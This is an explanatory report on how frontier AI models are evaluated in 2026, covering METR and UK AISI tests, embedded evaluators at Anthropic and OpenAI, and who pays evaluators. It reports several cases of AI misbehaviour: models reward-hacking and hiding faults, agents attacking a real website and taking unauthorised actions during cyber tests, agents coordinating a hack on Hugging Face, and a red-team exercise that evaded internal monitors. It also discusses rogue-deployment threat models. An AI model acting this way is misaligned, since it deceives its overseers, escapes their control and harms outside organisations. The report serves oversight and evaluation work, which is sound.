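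GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether this has happened, which is one argument for putting evaluators inside the company.

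### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026, a few weeks before METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The playbook's central idea is that an evaluator should decide what claim it wants to support before choosing how to test. The most important choice is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions and lets it recover from mistakes.

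OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- To claim that a model can or cannot do something, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might plausibly build.
- To claim that one model is better than another, it should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or the same group of harnesses for both.
- To claim that safeguards work, it should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could afford.

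A shared harness makes a comparison between models fair, but it may lack features that one model needs to show its full ability. In OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of a long task. An evaluator who left this feature out could still rank models, but might underestimate all of them.

OpenAI also lists five hazards that an evaluator should check for. Cheating, or reward hacking, inflates a score. So does contamination, when the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. Refusals and sandbagging lower the score. Broken tasks usually lower it too, for example when a necessary file is missing, but some contain accidental shortcuts that raise it. The playbook illustrates reward hacking with a test by METR, in which GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human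 reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

According to OpenAI, a good report identifies the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for each hazard. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does well on the last point because it shows how much the result depends on the treatment of cheating. OpenAI's summary of that report in its system card does less well because it omits the numbers that show this.

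The playbook gives sound advice on measurement, and much of it makes things harder for developers, because stronger tests produce more alarming results. But it covers only part of what makes an evaluation trustworthy. It does not set a minimum time for testing or limit a developer's power to edit the report. OpenAI also says the playbook does not try to resolve how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is Apollo's area of work.

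### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models in an exchange they published in August 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI's test of how often models invent facts shows how much the choice of measure matters. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. Declining looks better when a wrong answer could do serious harm, as in medicine, but a user who needs an answer and can check it might prefer o3. The companies could not determine from their own tests which behavior was better.

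Both companies in the exchange had expert testers and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But each knew its own models far better than its rival's, so the results were not the controlled comparison that OpenAI later described in its playbook. Because the models were already public, the findings could not affect their release. Each company also chose its own tests, so an outsider could not tell whether it had favoured areas where its own models did well.

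### When a test reaches real organisations

Removing a model's safeguards makes a test more informative but also makes an evaluator's mistakes more dangerous. In July 2026, two sets of cyber tests went beyond their intended boundaries. OpenAI (2026) described both on 4 August, separately from its agents' attack on Hugging Face that month.

Irregular ran one of them. It told the models they had no internet access and asked them to find hidden information inside a simulated environment. But a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet, and the made-up name of one target happened to match a real domain. An OpenAI model attacked the real website through a basic security flaw, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise, then found and used login details for it. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its investigation was still under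 way when OpenAI wrote about the incident. It had also found related incidents with other companies' models.

The other case was the UK AISI test in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them. In one, it reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The set-up did not work, and investigators found no sign that any real system had contacted it.

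UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some they were not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the open internet. The test began on 25 July. On 28 July, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

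OpenAI had already reported in its system card of 9 July that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in UK AISI's cyber tests. In one unsolvable task, the model ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at the institute.

Clearer instructions might have prevented some of what happened at UK AISI, because the agents knew they had access to the real internet. At Irregular, the instructions were already clear but false, so more clarity would not have helped. A model that believes it is in a closed exercise has no reason to avoid attacking a target, so the evaluator has to confirm that the test environment is isolated before the test begins.

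Irregular paused its evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and began a white paper on running cyber tests safely. OpenAI promised to review how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees on their scope and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, login details, monitoring, when to stop a test and how evaluators report incidents. OpenAI did not say which of these it would make a condition of access.

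Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

Evaluators could avoid many such accidents by cutting off the agents' internet access, but they would learn less about what a real attacker could do. A compromise would be to give agents an offline copy of the software that hackers commonly download. The agents could still find and use tools without touching anyone else's systems, but only the tools the evaluators had thought to include.

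## Evaluators who work inside the company

Testing a model through an interface shows what it can do but reveals little about how its developer uses it. Developers now use their most capable models, often before any outsider has tested them, to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. The damage such a model could do depends partly on which company systems it can access, whether anyone is watching it, and what happens when a monitor raises an alert.

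*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need access close to an employee's to judge the risks. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, usually while working in its offices. In March 2026 the practice consisted of one researcher working at one company for three weeks. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised embedded assessments, though the two companies have since carried out the promise very differently.

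### What employee-like access adds

An embedded evaluator can work with the systems the company actually uses, including unreleased models, training environments and the software that monitors AI agents. A developer could build a copy for outsiders to test, but its own systems change constantly, and an outsider could not easily check that the copy still matched. Some weaknesses are also very hard to spot from outside. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found one in Anthropic's monitoring that it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

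Logs and internal documents let an evaluator compare the company's claims with what happened. If a developer says its monitors catch misbehaving agents, an outside evaluator can ask for the figures, while an embedded one can read a sample of the agents' logs and look for misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

Staff can explain why they built a system the way they did and where they expect it to fail. They may also mention worries they have not raised with their managers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

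Having evaluators on site can be safer for the company than giving them the same access remotely. Remote evaluators need login details, which thieves can steal. When evaluators work on site, the company can supply their laptops, record what they do and check what they take away. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The drawback of on-site work is that evaluators overhear conversations and see things unrelated to their task.

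### Three weeks at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee initiated the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. For three weeks, one METR researcher played a misbehaving AI model and tried to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. METR (2026) reported in March that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic had already fixed some of them.

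The researcher needed only modest effort to get past the monitors, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The researcher had an advantage over a real model, though, because the monitors did not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A company can read the reasoning a model writes down. METR says that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same.

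METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff. It told the public that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Readers cannot check this, because the evidence is in the unpublished report. The secrecy is justified in this case, because a detailed account could help a model or a hacker evade the monitors.

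### A risk report on four companies

In February 2026, METR had begun a broader project on the same danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It relied mostly on models and information that the companies supplied, not on researchers at their offices, though it also used the findings from the three weeks at Anthropic. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

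METR examined whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required stealth or strategic judgement.

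The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. As for opportunity, the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and had weaknesses.

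METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company decided which non-public facts about itself could appear, and until it had approved those facts, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore cannot know whether any company besides the four that finished withdrew after reading an alarming private draft.

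METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, so the report is of little use for judging which of the four monitors its agents best.

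### Two visits to OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, sent two small teams to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One tested the company's monitoring of its internal agents from 21 July to 11 August, much as METR had done at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and supplied devices that "never left the premises".

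The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

The other team, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to their report, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. OpenAI originally gave the team two days and then invited them back twice, according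 to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Working on site let the team ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and request more transcripts when the first set proved limited. But Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigation is therefore probably better evidence that particular behaviors occurred than of how often they occurred.

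The team wrote that OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report said so. METR and Redwood could not tell readers as much about the monitoring test, which took place at OpenAI in the same weeks.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He saw them as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, a broader task than testing a monitor or investigating one attack. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the approach.

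The pledges left many terms to negotiate. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator but gave METR the fullest access.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the METR arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

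Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, since customers never agreed to the arrangement and a company must be able to consult its lawyers in private. The third is harder to judge, because an evaluator can study an agent's behaviour without knowing the model's architecture, but METR's Frontier Risk Report relied on architectural information to show that the companies' best models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Evaluators would need to know if a future design removed that limit.

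METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. CNA reports that METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

This right to object is important because readers cannot judge a redaction without seeing what was removed. If METR writes that Anthropic removed evidence essential to METR's conclusion without good reason, Anthropic's reputation suffers. The right works only if METR is willing to complain about a company whose cooperation it needs, and METR had been reluctant to contest redactions in the Frontier Risk Report.

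METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier would get less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier would do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

### The November report

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could bring dangerous abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. METR published its findings on 5 November.

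In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's description of its access at Anthropic. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and internal documents on research done by AI. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some particularly sensitive topics were excluded. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

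METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. METR needed inside access to include these models in its estimate.

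METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Both figures can be right. If AI makes 55% of a project's work 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, because the other 45% takes as long as before.

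The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rise look larger. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further gains over the next year, but said that it was not confident about this and that its understanding had changed several times during the project.

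METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, and acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

These cuts go well beyond the narrow ones Anthropic had promised three weeks earlier because METR did the work under older terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the project had begun well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it, according to NDTV. The report is therefore not a fair test of whether Anthropic keeps to the October rule, though it shows what the rule will have to settle.

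Figures on training efficiency, computing power and staffing are neither customer data nor legal advice, and most of them reveal little about a model's architecture. If customer data, legal advice and architecture are the only categories that can be redacted under the October rule, Anthropic could not have made many of the same cuts under it. But CNA describes these categories as examples, so there may be others. A category that covered anything useful to a competitor would include most of the evidence about how fast AI research is moving, and the promise of narrow redactions would mean little for this subject.

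McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it.

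The argument about a roadmap is serious, because if Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing it could lead several rivals to do the same. Redactions made for commercial reasons mainly protect Anthropic, and readers cannot tell which reason applies to a given redaction. Neither reason prevents Anthropic from showing the full report to people who would keep it confidential, such as a second evaluator or government officials with security clearances. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see it.

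The older terms protected METR's ability to publish its conclusions fairly well, but did little to protect its ability to publish the evidence for them. Anthropic let METR publish even unwelcome conclusions. In a separate review released the same day, METR wrote that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider could only have guessed at this, but METR had read both the public and private versions of the report.

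### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on talking to staff |
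| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, with a broader test of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training and fix faults | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

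These projects are useful because METR can choose its own priorities within the training run and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But the evaluators have less access than most people would expect from the term "employee-like". Von Arx points out that none of them can access OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

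Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings. But one of the main reasons to be on site is that people mention things in conversation that they would not put in a formal answer, and the rule makes those remarks less useful.

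OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it does not explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than those Anthropic gave METR a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

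Some former OpenAI safety researchers see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. He adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was Amodei's purpose in proposing embedded evaluators.

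### Seven design questions

These arrangements differ because of choices that the company and the evaluator have to make before the work begins. Charnock and colleagues identify seven of these choices and recommend how to make each one.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Many areas of the company's work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and model alignment |
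| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Both sides agree them in advance |
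| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or the government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government if other measures fail |

They chose the three areas in the first row because these are central to the risks of internal AI use, seem feasible to assess soon and are hard to examine from outside. The areas also depend on each other. If monitors are weak, a company needs tighter limits on what its agents can do. If evaluators find signs that a model deceives people, both the monitors and the limits have to be stronger.

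Continuous assessment has a practical advantage because a company changes its models and safeguards every few weeks. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. An evaluator who stays can check whether a fix works. METR and Redwood had not done this when they published their summary.

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive information when an evaluation is published, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would publish a response saying which recommendations it planned to adopt. They also want the developer to give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request for information, so that the evaluator can report the refusal.

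One of their suggestions for reassuring companies works against these aims. They say a contract could let the developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, to reduce legal and reputational risk. The Frontier Risk Report had a similar clause. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to take part, but if companies withdraw whenever the findings are bad, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is. A contract could solve most of this problem by letting the evaluator announce the withdrawal.

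The legal worry has some basis. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They think developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never uncover wrongdoing would not reassure anyone.

### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks METR's team of six is far too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with them. He has seen small teams audit large organisations and find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, but leave the rest unexamined.

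The work so far partly supports him. One researcher found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks, so a small team can be useful. But METR's November study took 11 weeks and covered only the speed of research at one company. Detailed quarterly reports on monitoring, permissions and alignment would take much more work.

A small team is more likely to miss rare problems than common ones. Suppose evaluators have time to read a random 10% of a company's agent logs. If a kind of misbehaviour appears in 30 logs, they have about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in only two, the chance is 19%. Six people may therefore be enough to discover that agents routinely ignore their instructions, but not to rule out a single well-hidden act of sabotage.

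Evaluators can improve these odds by choosing where to look. Staff can tell evaluators which systems they trust least, and monitors can pick out suspicious logs. AI agents can read the rest, but their analysis can be unreliable, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. If the agents run on the developer's own models, evaluators might also be relying on the system whose honesty they are trying to check.

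As a remedy, Krell proposes that Anthropic embed more evaluators as its models become more capable, but a shortage of qualified people makes this difficult. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded work to draw some evaluators away from pre-deployment testing, at least until the field grows. Companies could ease the shortage a little by using standard contracts and assigning an employee to help evaluators find what they need, so that evaluators spend less time on paperwork.

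### Capture and the bank examiner

Adding people would not prevent capture, in which inspectors come to share the outlook of the organisation they inspect or go easy on it to stay welcome. Embedded evaluators get to know the people whose work they judge. They also need the company's goodwill, and METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that this need can affect what evaluators write even when they work mostly from outside.

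Krell thinks Anthropic's comparison of METR with resident bank examiners works against the company, because large banks have teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. The examiners also have legal authority, so a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR.

American law also bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule to support a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer's competitors, which would protect the developer's secrets. But the banking rule covers jobs at the examined bank itself, so it removes a reason for examiners to go easy on that bank. Evaluators probably need both restrictions, because someone who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a motive to go easy on it, even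 if they never reveal its secrets to OpenAI.

Some limits on embedded evaluators look less suspicious because established inspection systems have similar ones. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of a research team, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also needs a country's consent to each nuclear inspector it sends, partly so that the country can protect industrial secrets. The European Central Bank's inspectors work within a scope set in advance and have read-only access to a bank's systems. But these inspectors can accept such limits more easily than METR can, because their right to inspect does not depend on the goodwill of those they inspect.

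Until evaluators have a similar right, companies and evaluators can borrow other protections from banking. METR could rotate its staff between Anthropic, OpenAI and its own offices so that nobody spends years with the same colleagues, but the companies would then worry more about leaks. A second organisation could instead review a sample of METR's work at Anthropic, including the full version of a redacted report. It could see whether METR had softened a finding, and Anthropic would have to trust only a few more people with its secrets.

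## Who pays the evaluator and who controls publication

METR could rotate its staff at Anthropic and let a second organisation check its work, but Anthropic would still decide how long METR stays. Developers have this power over every evaluator they invite, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient even if they are unpaid.

### How the conflict arises

The company chooses its own evaluator, so it can pick the strictest one available or one whose methods and outlook it already likes.

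The AI company decides what the evaluator may see. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI gave its four embedded evaluators very different amounts of time and access in November 2026. When evaluators negotiate separately, one that asks for too much can lose the work to one that asks for less.

The company may also pay the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many evaluators are small, so regular contracts from one developer can make them dependent on it. Their staff may also have a personal stake in AI companies, because some used to work for one and hold shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work for one later.

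Finally, the company decides whether to invite the evaluator back. For example, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week assessment with a second in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access. Transluce has good reason to want the second assessment, but it could lose it if OpenAI dislikes the first report.

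Suppose a company invites an evaluator back 90% of the time after a mild report. An evaluator that writes only mild reports can expect nine more engagements on average. If a single harsh report cuts the chance of the next invitation to 50%, and later chances return to 90%, that number falls to five. A non-profit that charges nothing would lose no fees, but it would still lose an average of four chances to study an unreleased model.

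Nobody has measured the real odds, but METR and Redwood Research have described the pressure. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. According to the Reuters article in The Indian Express, this concern affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings.

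METR takes no money from AI companies, so it was not being cautious to protect a fee. It was worried partly on the public's behalf, since the public would learn less if developers stopped inviting outsiders. Even so, readers got a report that METR had softened in places with the company's future cooperation in mind.

Paying the evaluator has done more obvious damage in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues write that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

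An auditor's other business with a client can matter more than the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud rather than risk losing a valuable client, and Enron collapsed.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic chose to pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

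The two investments would average at least $400 million a year, about five times the implied budget of UK AISI and 40 times that of the American centre. But the money covers building capacity in the field, and Accenture may also evaluate other developers, so the figure does not measure how much Anthropic will spend on having its own models examined.

Accenture has a great deal of other business with Anthropic. According to Anthropic (2025), the two formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, its parent company would have to explain it to clients it had encouraged to use the model.

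Accenture could survive the loss of Anthropic's evaluation fees more easily than a small firm could, which gives it some protection from the conflict of interest. It also knows how businesses use AI, and its clients would suffer if it missed a fault. These are reasons to expect competent work, but they do not remove the conflict. Arthur Andersen was also a large firm when it failed as Enron's auditor.

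Anthropic says that in the long term, pooled or government funding should replace direct payment. It had already proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation." Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that, until such a system exists, the company plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators.

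This is a notable admission from a company that benefits from choosing and paying its own evaluator. Anthropic could act on it without waiting for a law, by giving the money for evaluations to an independent trust and letting the trustees choose who examines Claude.

METR is funded by donations instead of fees and pays for its own work at Anthropic, though it still depends on developers for free use of their models. Donations let it study subjects that no company would pay for and publish a harsh report without losing a fee. But donors can have interests of their own, as David Sacks's complaint about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors suggests. Donations may also be too small for the work that developers now want. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*,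 2026).

A publicly funded evaluator does not depend on fees or donors, but politicians can cut its budget or change its priorities. Government evaluators also need the developer's consent when no law gives them access. Public funding does not guarantee that results will be published. The American centre, for example, stopped publishing its reports.

| Source of money | Example | What it helps with | What can still bias the evaluator |
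|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Accenture at Anthropic | Pays for large teams quickly | The client can end the contract or take away other business |
| Donations and free model use | METR | No fee to lose after a harsh report | The developer controls access, and donors may have interests |
| Public money | UK AISI | No commercial client | Political pressure, and dependence on voluntary access |

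In all three cases, the developer can still refuse to invite the evaluator back, so changing who pays the evaluator without changing who chooses it would solve only part of the problem.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they inspect comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

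The economists worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 factories. They left some under the existing system and randomly chose others for a new one, which had four main features:

1. The organisers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
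3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while independent measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their clients pass, but not if they were measuring honestly.

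Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made the largest cuts.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. But the economists introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of central payment from that of the re-checks. A reform that adopted only central payment might achieve much less.

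### How far Gujarat resembles AI

The two cases are most alike in their incentives, since the company under inspection can choose the inspector and withhold future work. But no comparable experiment exists for AI, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. METR and UK AISI have published many findings that developers would rather not see.

AI systems are much harder to measure than chimney emissions. A second inspector can return to a chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. But METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was counted, so two honest evaluators could reach very different figures. A re-check that gives a different result therefore does not prove bias. The second team would need the first team's logs and scoring rules to find out why the results differed.

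Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and a regulator that could punish them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations can test them well, so the same evaluators would test the same companies repeatedly even under random assignment. The law required the factories to be audited, but most AI developers can still refuse a test. The factories cut their pollution when a regulator was likely to see an accurate reading and could act on it. A more honest AI evaluator might not change a company's behaviour if nobody with power over the company reads the report.

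Even so, re-checks may transfer better than the other parts of the experiment. A developer could give a second evaluator access to one test in ten, chosen at random after the first evaluator had finished. Nobody would know in advance which tests would be re-checked, so the first evaluator would have a reason to be careful with all of them. This would also cost far less than repeating every test.

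### How findings disappear before publication

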